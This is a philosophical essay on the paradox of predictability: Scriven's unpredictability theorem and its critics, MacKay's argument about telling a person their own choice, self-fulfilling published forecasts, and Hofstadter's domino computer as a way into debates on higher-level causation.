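Rummens and Cuypers regard the obedient device as an exception and expect that such equations will generally have no solution. A simple count suggests otherwise, since only one of the four possible devices makes every prediction false. With n possible outcomes, the share of possible devices that make every prediction false is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is a quarter for two outcomes and approaches 37 per cent as n grows. The count does not measure how common each kind of device is, but it does show that prediction fails because of the particular way the box responds.

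### Scriven's theorem

The debate began with a stronger claim. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) set out to prove that some predictions cannot be made, even in secret. He thought it unremarkable that announcing a prediction can spoil it, because the predictor can keep quiet. "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not," he wrote. He therefore considered someone who works out the prediction without being told it.

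His theorem concerns a predictor and a chooser, and it has three conditions:

1. The chooser decides rationally between two or more options and is physically able to take any of them.
2. The chooser wants to prove the predictor wrong, and values this more than getting the best option instead of the worst. In symbols, u > max ūᵢ − min ūᵢ, where ūᵢ is the value of option i when the predictor has predicted it and u is the extra value of a surprise.
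3. The chooser knows what information the predictor has, and has time to calculate everything that follows from it about the choice.

A diner might value soup at 5, salad at 3 and surprising a friend at 3. If the friend predicts soup, soup is worth 5 and salad is worth 3 + 3 = 6, so the diner orders salad. If the friend predicts salad, the diner orders soup.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the predictor's information implies that the chooser will take option m, and that this conclusion is true. The predictor is rational, so it draws the conclusion. The chooser has the same information, works out what the predictor has concluded, and takes a different option. The conclusion is then false, which contradicts the assumption that it was true. Scriven infers that the information implies either a false prediction or none at all.

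The chooser could also toss a coin, but a predictor who guesses will still be right half the time, or one time in n with n options. Duplicating the prediction and then defying it leaves no such chance. It also makes the theorem independent of any randomness in nature. Scriven pointed out that a programmer could give a computer the same motive, so he concluded that determinism is either false or does not imply that every system is predictable in principle. (A lucky guess is still not a prediction.)

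Scriven thought the chooser's decision can still be explained, because something causes it and people can find out afterwards what it was. He held that, quantum effects aside, any human or computer action can in principle be explained exactly, though he suspected that each explanation would have to appeal to a higher law than any yet discovered. If he is right, some explanations could never have served as predictions, so the half of the symmetry thesis that Hempel defended to the end is false.

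Hempel could have answered, at least for the box, that the wiring and the entry "green" explain the red flash, and that anyone who had known both beforehand could have deduced that the light would be red. But this does not help a predictor who has to make the entry and wants it to be correct. Hempel's own examples did not need this exception, because the predictions in them do not affect the outcome. An astronomer's calculation does not move the moon, and a doctor who discovers that a patient's skin is sensitive to radiation does not make it less sensitive. The symmetry thesis holds for the box only if it allows for who makes the prediction and what they do with it.

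Rummens and Cuypers also found a gap in Scriven's proof, which moves from what the information implies to what the predictor can deduce from it. Unlike implication, which is a relation between statements, deduction is a physical process that takes time and that a chooser can anticipate. In a deterministic world, complete information about the past implies what the chooser will do. The proof shows at most that the predictor cannot complete the deduction while the chooser can still respond to it.

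### Enough computation for both sides

David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson found a different weakness in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). They grant that the prediction will fail if the chooser, whom they call the avoider, duplicates it in time. But they ask whether the predictor and the avoider can both be as capable as the proof requires.

A predictor's failure proves something important only if the predictor had everything it could need, including enough computation. If it ran out of time, a faster one might have succeeded. The avoider also needs enough computation to work out the prediction before it has to choose. But how much each needs depends on the other. The avoider has to duplicate the predictor's whole calculation of what the avoider will do, and that calculation has to cover everything the avoider does before choosing, including the duplication.

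Let p be the amount of computation available to the predictor and a the amount available to the avoider. The predictor finishes if p is at least F(a), the amount it needs against that avoider, and the avoider finishes if a is at least G(p), the amount it needs against that predictor. Scriven's proof assumes that both finish for some pair of values p and a. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise.

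The premise is true for some functions. Suppose each side needs 10 hours plus half the time available to the other. Then 20 hours each is enough, since 10 + 20/2 = 20. Now suppose each side has to run the other's whole calculation and needs one more hour to finish its own. If the predictor has p hours and the avoider has a hours, they need p ≥ a + 1 and a ≥ p + 1, and no two numbers satisfy both. This seems closer to the situation Scriven describes, at least if the calculations are computationally irreducible and so have no shortcuts.

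If the premise is false, the result is not mysterious. When only the predictor finishes, its prediction is correct and the avoider never learns it. When the predictor does not finish, it can only guess. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to accept the premise and took the strangeness of Scriven's conclusion as a reason to reject it.

They also explain why the premise is easy to miss. Given any avoider, a predictor could in principle have enough computation to predict it, and given any predictor, an avoider could have enough to evade it. People summarize this as "both can have enough" and then take it to mean that both can have enough against each other. That doesn't follow, just as being able to build a tower taller than any given one doesn't mean that two towers can each be taller than the other.

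Lewis and Richardson argue that the predictor cannot succeed by working out a prediction and then reversing it, as is commonly suggested. Their argument applies however many times the predictor reverses its prediction. If it ever settles on a final one, the avoider will duplicate it and do the opposite.

Scriven might instead imagine an avoider with no limits, which postpones its choice until the duplication is complete or the predictor has clearly failed. Lewis and Richardson agree that nobody could predict such an avoider, but they deny that one is possible. If an avoider can be unlimited, so can a predictor. If either of them finishes when they compete, the other can finish too, which makes the Compatibility Premise true. If the premise is false, neither ever finishes, so the avoider would have to calculate forever, and Lewis and Richardson do not accept that this is possible even in principle.

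The objection does not refute a weaker claim, which Lewis and Richardson accept, that for any given predictor there could be an avoider it cannot predict. Scriven wanted a single avoider that no possible predictor could predict. The weaker claim is still a problem for Laplace, because it means that no predictor inside the world could be sure of predicting everything the world might contain.

### Fixing the time of the prediction

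Rummens and Cuypers think speed of calculation is irrelevant. They picture the contest as a series of moves: the predictor reaches a secret prediction, the avoider works it out and plans to defy it, the predictor revises it, and so on. If each move takes a finite time, the faster side may win, but for every predictor there could be a faster avoider. If both are infinitely fast, the prediction alternates endlessly between 0 and 1.

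The predictor is sure to win only if it is infinitely fast and the avoider is not, but then it can win by waiting until the avoider has no time left to react. A goalkeeper who dives after the ball has left the striker's boot has not predicted the kick. Rummens and Cuypers therefore require the predictor to commit to a prediction at a fixed interval before the action and to reveal it. The box then only has to reverse one symbol in the time available, without duplicating anything, and no amount of computation will help the predictor. As Ismael puts it, the order that matters is the causal one, in which the prediction always comes before the box's response.

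This reply works for the box, but Scriven was making a different claim. He expected nobody to be surprised that an announced prediction can fail, and wanted to show that a secret one must fail too. That requires the avoider to duplicate the predictor's calculation, so Lewis and Richardson's objection still applies to his theorem.

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) gives another reason, independent of speed, to doubt that two such opponents could exist. It studies "inference devices", which include instruments, memories and people with computers. Such a device has various settings and gives a yes-or-no answer. It can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, some setting guarantees a correct answer to "does the quantity have this value?" No device can infer its own answer, because both "yes" and "no" would be wrong answers to "will your answer be no?"

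Wolpert also proves that two devices cannot infer each other if each can have any setting regardless of the other's. Scriven's argument requires a very similar kind of mutual inference, since the predictor must be able to work out what the avoider will do and the avoider must be able to work out what the predictor will say. According to *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), such limits hold even if the universe has only finitely many possible states and the device is more powerful than any ordinary computer. The limits are narrow, however, because any quantity that can vary can be inferred by some possible device, including a quantity that another device cannot infer.

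### What the failure is due to

Nobody in this debate thinks the predictor can correctly predict what the machine will do. They disagree about why it fails and whether the failure reveals anything about determinism.

Rummens and Cuypers trace it to the predictor's place in the world. An embedded predictor is part of the world it predicts, so that its predictions are physical events with effects of their own. An external predictor stands outside that world and does not affect it. Let U₀ be the state of the world at the start. The laws then fix both the embedded predictor's entry and the light:

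P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀).

An external predictor succeeds if its prediction, P\*, equals A. Since P\* appears in neither equation, it can take whatever value is needed. If the embedded predictor writes "red" by default, the external one concludes that the light will be green, and it is right. The embedded predictor succeeds only if P = A, but both values are already set, and the box's wiring ensures that they differ. The box cannot do the opposite of what the external predictor concludes, because it would have to do something other than what it does.

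Being embedded in the system can make a prediction fail only if the prediction influences the event it is about. Astronomers live in the solar system and predict Jupiter's position very well, because their calculations have no noticeable effect on its orbit.

*Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) shows where the calculation of a predictor inside the system it predicts would fail. A row of dominoes is falling, and a heavy block fits into either of two slots by the last domino. In the nearer slot the block props the domino up, and in the farther slot it leaves the domino room to fall. A computer in the same sealed room has to predict whether the last domino will fall. It signals "fall" by using its mechanical arm to put the block in the nearer slot, and "stand" by putting it in the farther one, so either prediction makes the domino do the opposite.

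The computer simulates everything in the room, including itself, moment by moment. When the simulation reaches the moment at which the arm moves, the arm's direction depends on the computer's final answer, which the computer has not reached yet. The computer could start from a provisional answer. If that answer is that the domino will fall, the simulated arm puts the block in the nearer slot and the simulated domino stands. If the computer then changes its provisional answer to say that the domino will stand, the simulated domino falls. The simulation can repeat this loop forever.

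Syrakos concludes that the paradox comes from mixing mental and physical terms. A block in a slot means "fall" only to a mind that has adopted the convention. Described without the word "predict", the task is to get either the block in the nearer slot and the domino falling, or the block in the farther slot and the domino standing. The block makes both impossible. Nobody would find it paradoxical that a person cannot do this, or blame determinism.

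This seems right about determinism, and for the dominoes and the box the physical description leaves nothing out. It does leave something out when the counterpredictive system is a person. A stubborn diner will defy a prediction whether it is spoken, written in a note or conveyed by a raised eyebrow. These signals have little in common physically, but the diner learns from all of them what someone expects. A physical account could explain the diner's response to each, but only a description in terms of meanings and motives explains why the response is always the same.

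Ismael looks for the fault in the idea of a Laplacean predictor. For any list of events up to the moment before the flash, Newton's laws allow a world in which all those events happen and the light is green, and another in which they all happen but something not on the list interferes and the light is not green. The list determines the outcome only when combined with the statement that the list is complete. A predictor inside the world could collect facts forever without learning that it had them all.

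Under relativity, a burst of radiation can arrive from outside any region that the predictor has surveyed. If the burst sets out from 15 million kilometres away one minute before the flash, it will reach the box in time to affect it, but a predictor who has to answer when the burst sets out cannot yet know about it. Ismael concludes that determinism does not make an all-knowing embedded predictor possible.

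This is a good argument against such predictors, but it does not explain why the entered prediction fails. An engineer who sees someone else enter "green" can confidently predict a red flash without knowing the state of distant space. Dorst makes a similar point about measurement errors in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*. One could design a box that tolerates small uncertainties, so that even an imperfect predictor could predict its flash, but any prediction that predictor entered would still be wrong. Ismael's account of interference explains this better. When the prediction is one of the causes of the flash, the predictor has to predict its own prediction, and the box makes any prediction it enters false.

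Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that we need not deny that an all-knowing predictor is possible. They compare the puzzle to a person who claims to predict correctly that you will have eggs for breakfast, but adds that you will decide against eggs when you hear the prediction. This claim contradicts itself whether or not determinism is true, and however much the speaker knows. It would still contradict itself if it came from a being that received news from the future instead of calculating it.

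Dorst accepts that the combination is logically impossible but still wants to know why, just as mathematicians who have proved a theorem may look for another proof that explains it. Dorst is puzzled by how a box that the predictor has not yet met can guarantee that the predictor will fail to work out the future from the laws and the initial state. Dorst answers that the laws of nature are only a summary of everything that ever happens, including what the box will do, so a predictor who has not yet met the box cannot know them.

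The puzzle doesn't seem to require such a broad conclusion. The predictor can still know what will happen. In Rummens and Cuypers's example, it knows that the light will be green while "red" is written on the slip of paper. The case is harder if the box reads the part of the predictor's memory that holds its conclusion, because then no conclusion stored there can be correct. But the wiring explains this too, since the box now responds to the memory instead of the slip of paper.

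The philosopher Victor Gijsbers connects the puzzle to Turing's proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could write a program that, like the box, does the opposite of what is predicted. The program would apply the algorithm to itself, then run for ever if the answer is "it stops" and stop if the answer is "it runs for ever". The algorithm would be wrong about this program, so no such algorithm can exist.

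Gijsbers concludes from this that the paradox requires neither revealing the prediction nor a predictor that is part of the world, and Takács defends this conclusion in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*. An external predictor must also calculate the outcome from the initial state by some method. If a system inside the world can carry out the same method and then do the opposite of what it predicts, the external predictor will fail as well.

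The comparison with Turing's proof is illuminating, but the conclusion doesn't hold for the box. As Syrakos points out, Turing's result concerns what a program will do over unlimited time, whereas the box flashes at a set time. Suppose the box contained a computer that tried to duplicate an external predictor's simulation of the world. The simulation would have to include the computer itself, and it would be unfinished when the box had to flash. The box would then flash whichever light its wiring selects in that case. The external predictor has no deadline inside the world, so it could complete the simulation and find out which light that was.

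### Predictions that the box cannot defeat

An onlooker who knows the wiring and sees the entry can predict the flash every time, because ruling out one of two colours leaves only the other. If the box had ten lights and lit one of the nine that the predictor had not named, the onlooker would know much less. Scriven made this point against critics who said a contrary person is perfectly predictable.

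A contrary chooser might try to defy the onlooker's prediction too, but with n options, it can prove at most n − 1 different predictions wrong. If two people make different predictions about a red-or-green choice, one of them will be right.

A prediction can also succeed if it stays hidden. Takács describes someone who works out how an acquaintance, Jacob, will vote, and posts him the prediction in a letter that he reads only after the election. But people usually want predictions so that they can act on them, and acting on a prediction may give it away. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent looks at a driver's terrible record and refuses to cover the car against collisions. The driver can tell from the refusal what the agent expects, and may start to drive more carefully. Scriven advises a predictor with effective secret information to save it until there is a great deal to gain,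 because using it is likely to ruin it.

A published prediction can still come true if the forecaster allows for its effect. The social scientist Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can sometimes publish the exact share of the vote that a candidate will get. Suppose a candidate's supporters are less likely to vote the better the forecast looks, so that a published forecast of x per cent produces a vote of 70 − x/4 per cent. If the pollster publishes 60 per cent, the candidate will get only 55 per cent, but if the pollster publishes 56 per cent, the candidate will get 70 − 56/4 = 56 per cent, as predicted.

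Scriven objected that voters may not respond so smoothly. The predicted winner changes when the forecast crosses 50 per cent, and some people may change their vote at exactly that point. Suppose the candidate gets 45 per cent of the vote if the published forecast is above 50 per cent, and 55 per cent otherwise. Then every forecast the pollster could publish is wrong. But a pollster who knows how the voters respond can still privately predict the correct result, whatever figure is published.

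## A person who is told what they will choose

The red-and-green box is wired to make predictions about it fail, and Scriven's diner wants to surprise a friend, but most people who hear a forecast of their own behaviour have no wish to defy it. Donald MacKay (1922–1987), a Scottish physicist who turned to brain research, argued that the problem arises for them too. He thought that even if the brain worked like clockwork, nobody could give a perfectly cooperative person a prediction of their next choice that the person would be bound to believe.

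The idea grew out of a puzzle that MacKay put in about 1952 to the Ratio Club, a group of scientists in London that included Turing. Suppose you could look at any part of your own brain. Looking at the part that handles vision would change it, so other people could see it in some states that you never could. *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science* (Coghill, 2023) describes how MacKay moved from this puzzle to the part of the brain that stores a person's beliefs.

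### MacKay's argument

MacKay's example was a choice between porridge and prunes for breakfast. Assume that determinism is true, and that an observer has a complete description of a woman's brain and of everything that will affect it before she chooses. The observer deduces that she will choose porridge. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), MacKay asks what would happen if she were to believe what the observer has written down. With a later refinement that Coghill reports, the argument has four steps:

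1. The description covers the part of her brain that stores her beliefs. At this point she has not seen the description, so she has no belief about it.
2. If she reads the description and believes it, that part of her brain changes. The description is now out of date, and the observer's deduction no longer has a sound starting point.
3. The observer could instead write an adjusted description, which gives the state her brain will be in once she has read and believed it. If she believes this one, she will be right.
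4. If she disbelieves the adjusted description, her brain will not be in the state it gives. She will then be right to disbelieve it.

| What the observer writes | If she never sees it | If she believes it | If she disbelieves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date of the next eclipse | true | true | true |
| The original description of her brain | true | false | false |
| The adjusted description | false | true | false |

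The original description is false in the last column because just reading it changes her brain. She would be right to accept the date of the eclipse and wrong to reject it, but neither description of her brain meets both conditions.

MacKay concluded that no single account of the choice is one that both the observer and the woman would be right to believe. As long as the observer doesn't tell her his description, he is right to believe it, but she would be wrong to, and he knows this. MacKay therefore called the description "valid" for the observer but not true, because he thought anyone would be right to believe a truth. She would be right to believe that she has a decision to make, that nobody else will make it for her, and that she will be responsible for it.

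MacKay called this logical indeterminacy, or logical relativity. Norman (2004), in *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay*, stresses that it does not mean people may believe whatever they like. A third person who watched the woman and the observer should conclude that they are right to hold different beliefs. After breakfast the difference disappears, because the woman can read the observer's notes and agree that they describe her brain as it was.

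### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

In an earlier essay, *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, MacKay gave a simpler reason why the observer cannot tell her what she will choose. If he adjusts his prediction for the effect of telling her, he must adjust it again for the effect of telling her the new prediction, and so on without end.

This argument has a gap, as MacKay's own example of breathing shows. A person who reads a report of her breathing rate may get excited and breathe faster. Suppose that a report of x breaths a minute makes her breathe 12 + x/4 times a minute. If the observer writes 14, she will breathe 15.5 times. If he corrects the report to 15.5, she will breathe 15.875 times, and each further correction will bring the report closer to 16. He can instead skip the corrections by solving x = 12 + x/4 and writing 16, which will be right. MacKay accepted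 in 1960 that an observer could do this for breathing, though not for beliefs.

Simon's pollster uses the same method to publish a correct forecast. Let R(x) be the share of the vote a candidate gets after a published forecast of x, with both numbers between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps, at least one forecast will come true when published. Simon published this general result in 1954, as did the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, whose version was not about elections. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains it.

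The proof considers the gap between the result and the forecast, R(x) − x. Because a vote share must be between 0 and 1, the gap cannot be negative at a forecast of 0 or positive at a forecast of 1. The gap is continuous, so it must equal zero at some forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct. If R(x) = 0.7 − 0.3x, for example, the pollster solves x = 0.7 − 0.3x and gets x = 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. The proof countered the economist Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that a published economic forecast necessarily invalidates itself.

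The proof fails if R jumps, as it does for Scriven's voters, who react when the predicted winner changes at one half. If the result is 0.55 after any forecast up to and including one half, and 0.45 after any higher forecast, the gap falls to 0.05 at one half and is negative above it, so it never equals zero.

Even when a correct forecast exists, a pollster may be unable to find it. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, points out that a confident public forecast can attract voters to the favourite, make the favourite's supporters complacent or rouse the other side, and that nobody can tell beforehand which effect will dominate. A forecaster interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) blamed complacency for Labour's defeat in the British election of 1970, which the party had expected to win by a landslide. He said Labour's voters stayed at home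 on a lovely summer's day because they thought the party had already won. He may be right, but nobody can test his explanation by rerunning the election without the polls.

Simon's theorem requires a continuous response, so it doesn't apply directly to a choice between porridge and prunes, which has no intermediate options. With two options, both possible announcements would be false only if the woman would respond to each by choosing the other. A cooperative person would not do this, so at least one announcement would come true. Major C. W. Hume, a member of MacKay's audience, asked about a contrary man who will choose prunes if he hears "porridge". The scientist could say "porridge" and privately write down "prunes". MacKay replied that the scientist could not then claim that the man ought to believe what he had heard, and that the private note would lose its value if the man saw it.

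### Could she really disbelieve it?

The fourth step of the argument is open to a serious objection. In a deterministic world, the observer can also work out whether the woman will believe the adjusted description. If he finds that she will, the case in which she correctly disbelieves it will never arise.

In 1978 the philosopher William Hasker put a version of this to MacKay, using a prediction that included the statement that the person would believe it. MacKay answered that, logically, disbelief would still make the prediction false. Hasker replied that by this standard no such prediction could ever succeed, so MacKay's conclusion was an empty tautology. Coghill imagines an observer who finds a statement that a person will believe if shown it, and who correctly predicts that they will believe it. He considers this a strong counterexample because MacKay's definition of freedom requires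 that the person could falsify the prediction, and here they cannot. As a trivial illustration, he says that an observer could tell him before a hotel breakfast that he will have the full English without beans, and he would believe it because he would never have beans. The breakfast example shows that a person can be told a prediction, believe it and be right, but it doesn't show that they are unable to falsify it.

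Feucht (1999) argues in *Determinism and the Semidecidability of a Free Choice* that MacKay assumes the free will he is trying to prove, because he lets the person decide whether to believe the prediction. This seems right. The fourth step does show that a description that becomes true only if she believes it gives her no independent reason to believe it, but it doesn't show that she is able to disbelieve it.

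Reading the description changes the exact state of her brain, but it may not change her choice, because many different brain states may lead to porridge. Suppose a friend tells her, "You'll have porridge, you always do." If she would choose porridge whether or not she believed him, she would be right to accept the prediction and wrong to reject it. In this respect the prediction is like the date of the eclipse, even though choosing porridge is a voluntary act.

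MacKay came close to admitting this. Coghill quotes his concession that a person may have almost as much reason as an observer to accept a description of their brain if it is vague enough, looks far enough ahead or concerns unrelated parts of the brain. But in his early essay, MacKay also claimed that nobody can predict a person's voluntary acts to them, and he used this to distinguish choices from sneezes. His argument doesn't support so broad a claim, because it applies only to complete descriptions of what the person believes and to predictions of choices that would change if those beliefs did.

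### A truth that one person cannot believe

MacKay's argument started a long exchange in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. *Free will in a mechanistic universe?* (Landsberg and Evans, 1970) discussed the argument there, and MacKay cited the article the following year in a reply to several critics. A dispute over the word "true" had begun in 1960, when the philosopher C. J. F. Williams accepted that the person cannot believe the observer's prediction but denied that this makes the prediction any less true.

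Williams compared it with the statement that a man is mistaken in thinking a shop is open. Other people can truly say this of him, but he cannot consistently believe it of himself while he is making the mistake. The statement is still true for everyone, including him. MacKay replied that the two cases differ because a woman who has not yet chosen her breakfast has made no error, whereas the man has made one and can accept that he was mistaken once he corrects it.

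The difference is real, but it doesn't justify MacKay's use of "true". Suppose a sealed envelope contains a note that reads "Nina does not know what this note says." Nina has made no error, and the note is true. If she opens the envelope and reads the note, it becomes false. She can't learn that it is true by reading it, but nobody would conclude that it had been true only for other people. Similarly, the observer's original description of the woman's brain is true as long as she does not see it, and she would make it false by believing it.

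In reply to another critic, John Watkins, MacKay conceded much of this. He agreed that the person has no reason to deny that distant observers have a correct prediction, and would be deluded to think he could falsify it while they kept it secret. Norman compares this to a blank cheque. The woman can believe that whatever the observer has predicted is correct, provided she doesn't find out what it is. Norman takes the comparison to favour MacKay, because filling in the cheque would make it invalid. But if she can rightly believe that a correct prediction exists, then the observer knows something she doesn't, and his account is valid from more than just his own standpoint.

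Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, reaches the same conclusion but calls the indeterminacy epistemic rather than logical. People deliberating must treat several options as open because they do not yet know which they will choose. Fink suspects, but does not prove, that some predictions of a person's choices could include the effects of announcing them.

### Coghill's charge and his repair

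Coghill also accuses MacKay of a modal fallacy, which is a mistake about what the word "necessarily" applies to. Let B be the woman's original brain state and A her choice of porridge. Determinism supports the first of these statements but not the second:

- Necessarily, if B then A.
- If B, then necessarily A.

For example, it is necessarily true that if Tom is a bachelor, he is unmarried, but it doesn't follow that Tom, who is a bachelor, could never have married. According to Coghill, MacKay needs a claim of the second kind when he says that the choice is inevitable for the observer but not for the woman. With only the first kind, the choice is not inevitable for anyone. Everyone must accept the statement "if B then A", and the woman can accept it without being in state B.

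The charge is a good objection to the word "inevitable", but MacKay could rely on a weaker claim that involves no fallacy. In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970), he explained that a claim has a person's "unconditional assent" if accepting the theory and data behind it logically commits them to it. The date of an eclipse qualifies, even though the solar system might have been arranged differently. In this sense, an observer who accepts B and the laws is committed to A, but the woman isn't, because if she came to believe that she was in state B, she would no longer be in it.

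Coghill's repair distinguishes two possible worlds. In the first, only the observer knows the description, so B holds and A follows. In the second, the observer tells the woman, so B does not hold. Together, "if B then A" and "not B" imply nothing about her breakfast. Coghill infers that in the second world both porridge and prunes are possible, and that her future is therefore open.

This inference doesn't work. Suppose a match is off if it rains, and it isn't raining. The match may still be off, because a burst pipe could already have flooded the pitch. Similarly, a woman who has read the description is in a different brain state, C. If determinism is true, C and the laws fix her choice just as firmly as B and the laws would have. The observer has to start a new calculation from C, and he can complete it as long as he doesn't tell her the result.

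### What the argument limits

MacKay did not think his argument limited explanation. He wrote in 1970 that determinism would make human actions both explicable afterwards and predictable in principle by observers who take no part. The woman's brain state and the laws are sufficient for her choice, the imagined observer can obtain them, and nothing in the argument prevents her from following his account once she has eaten. The account may be too long for anyone to follow, but that is a separate difficulty. Nor does the argument limit prediction by an observer who keeps the prediction to himself, as laboratory experimenters can when they predict a volunteer's choice.

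It limits what she can accept about herself before she chooses. She cannot use the observer's original description to predict her own choice, although she can use it afterwards to help explain that choice. As with the box, the symmetry thesis holds for the silent observer but not for everyone who might want the prediction.

The same limit applies to observers who join the conversation. In *Machines, Brains, and Persons* (1985), MacKay extended the argument to two people in dialogue, each of whom forms a picture of what the other thinks and wants. When a buyer and a seller haggle over a house, a complete description of the seller's beliefs has to include what she thinks the buyer believes. If the buyer read and believed that description, his beliefs would change, and her picture of them might change too as he spoke. So neither can have a complete account of the pair that both would be bound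 to accept. Coghill notes that a third person could in principle have one, as long as he listened without speaking.

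## Whether a system that represents itself can be explained at one level

MacKay's observer describes a woman's brain while she thinks about porridge and prunes. The observer's account and the woman's may both be right about why she eats porridge. If so, does either make the other unnecessary? It helps to ask this first about a machine that has no thoughts.

### A domino that never falls

In *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter imagines a computer made of dominoes. A spring stands each domino up again shortly after it falls, so signals can run along the chains, split, join and go round in loops. The network tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone places 641 dominoes end to end in a reserved stretch and tips over the first domino in the network. Different loops then check whether 2, 3 and other numbers divide 641. If one does, a signal runs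 down a row Hofstadter calls the divisor stretch; otherwise that row stays standing.

Hofstadter leaves the details open, but a loop could test for divisibility by 3 as follows. While one signal runs along the 641 input dominoes, another goes round a ring of three dominoes at the same speed. When the first signal reaches the end, the second has completed 213 laps and is two dominoes into the next, so 3 does not divide 641. The network only has to test the primes up to 25, because a number that is not prime has a prime divisor no larger than its square root, and the square root of 641 is about 25.3. Dividing 641 by any of these primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23) leaves a remainder, so 641 is prime.

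An observer who does not know what the network is for points to a domino in the divisor stretch and asks why it never falls. One answer is that its neighbour never falls, and another is that 641 is prime. Both are true, but Hofstadter considers the first absurdly short-sighted and the second "the best explanation, perhaps even the only explanation".

The second answer relies on an unstated premise, because 641 being prime doesn't by itself explain why the domino stays standing. The premise is that the network knocks this domino over exactly when the number entered has a divisor other than 1 and itself, and 641 has none. Anyone who knows this can predict what will happen with other inputs. The domino will stand for 643, which is prime, and fall for 649, which is 11 × 59. Someone who knows only the first answer can predict only that the domino will do whatever its neighbour does.

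The second answer also applies to other machines. A laptop contains no dominoes, but if its program is correct, it will not report a divisor of 641 either. The same is true of a child who does the divisions on paper without mistakes.

For some questions, though, the neighbour matters more. If someone pushes the neighbour over by hand, the domino will fall even though 641 is still prime. If someone enters 642 and the domino still stands, primality cannot be the reason, because 642 is even, but a person who follows the chain back may find a domino glued to the table.

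An answer between these two, at Marr's level of representation and algorithm, is that none of the loops found a divisor. If the loops test possible divisors one at a time, starting with the smallest, the domino will fall much sooner for 642, which 2 divides, than for 667, which is 23 × 29. Knowing that neither number is prime isn't enough to predict this difference, and a laptop that uses a different test might take equally long for both.

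So calling it "perhaps even the only explanation" is too strong. A complete record of the falling dominoes entails that this one stands, which is all that Hempel and Oppenheim required of an explanation. But like the cell histories of Bedau's glider gun, the record does not show that a different arrangement would have given the same result.

### Do higher levels cause anything?

Hofstadter wants the example to apply to brains. If someone asked why a neuron in his brain never fires while he listens to a piece of music, one could answer that the neurons connected to it never fire together, or that he does not like Fats Domino's style. Hofstadter borrows a question from the neurologist Roger Sperry, who asked which of the many forces inside the skull control the others.

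The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that the physical forces do all the pushing, so that a taste in music can have effects only if it is itself something physical. Philosophers call this the exclusion argument. It can be set out in four steps:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. A taste or a belief depends on a physical state of the brain but is not identical to it.
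3. An event does not have two separate sufficient causes, except in unusual cases, such as when two gunmen happen to shoot the same victim at the same moment.
4. So the taste does not cause the neuron's silence, because physical causes are already enough to produce it.

Kim argued against philosophers who accept both of the first two steps. He himself rejected the second for beliefs and desires. If a belief is the physical state that produces the action, it can cause the action.

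Critics replied that the argument would also imply that genes and neurons cause nothing, since they too depend on smaller things. Kim answered that a whole object has physical powers that its parts lack, just as a ten-kilogram table can break someone's toe though none of its molecules could.

According to the exclusion argument, gravity, the springs and the layout are enough to keep the domino standing, so primality plays no causal role.

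Interventionists, of whom the philosopher James Woodward is the best known, start from a different idea of what a cause is. For them, X is a cause of Y if changing X from outside, without affecting Y by some other route, would change Y. Adding one domino to the input makes the domino in the divisor stretch fall. Adding two leaves it standing, because 643 is also prime. Whether it falls therefore varies with whether the number entered is prime, and it also varies with whether its neighbour falls. These causes do not compete, because they answer different questions about what would have happened if something had been changed. (Nobody can stop 641 from being prime. What people can change is how many dominoes they put in, so the cause is that the number entered is prime.)

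A higher-level cause may even be the better one to cite. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet colour is enough to make it peck, but it would have pecked at a crimson triangle too. Saying that it pecked because the triangle was scarlet gives the false impression that the shade mattered. Christian List draws on a similar idea in his account of free will.

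The philosopher Michael Baumgartner objected that no one can carry out the interventionists' test on a higher-level cause. To isolate one cause, an experimenter holds the others fixed, but nobody can change the number of dominoes while leaving every domino in place. Woodward replied that an experimenter needs to hold fixed only what could vary independently. This seems right, since emptying a jar has effects even though nobody can empty it without removing what is inside.

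In *Top-down causation and emergence*, the physicist George Ellis proposes a similar test, which is to change a condition at the higher level and see whether events at the lower level change. If someone pushes in a piston, for example, the gas has less room and its molecules move faster. The test works, but it doesn't refute Kim, who could point out that the piston is also made of molecules, which strike the molecules of the gas.

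Kim and the interventionists could agree about how every domino moves and still disagree about what counts as a cause. For Kim, a cause has to supply the push, so primality isn't one. Interventionists count primality as a cause because the outcome varies with it. Their idea is more useful here because an explanation shows what an outcome depended on, though that doesn't prove Kim wrong about pushes.

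### Three claims about levels

Someone who says that a single level is not enough may mean only that *no one level gives humans understanding*. There is good evidence for this, such as the molecule-by-molecule account of the heated bottle. Ellis (2005), in *Physics and the Real World*, asks why an aircraft is flying. It flies because the air presses harder on the underside of its wings than on the top, because a trained pilot is flying it to a timetable, and because engineers designed it to fly. An engineer trying to improve the wing needs to know about the pressure, while a passenger wondering why there are no Sunday flights needs to know about the timetable.

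They may instead mean that *no one level supports every prediction*. This is true of human predictors, who cannot tell from the timetable that ice on the wings will bring the aircraft down, or from the airflow when it will take off. In a deterministic world, an external predictor with unlimited computing power could work out both from the particles, but it would have to include particles outside the aircraft, as in the example of the light from Sirius. It would also have to know which arrangements of particles count as a take-off, because the calculation itself would give only their positions.

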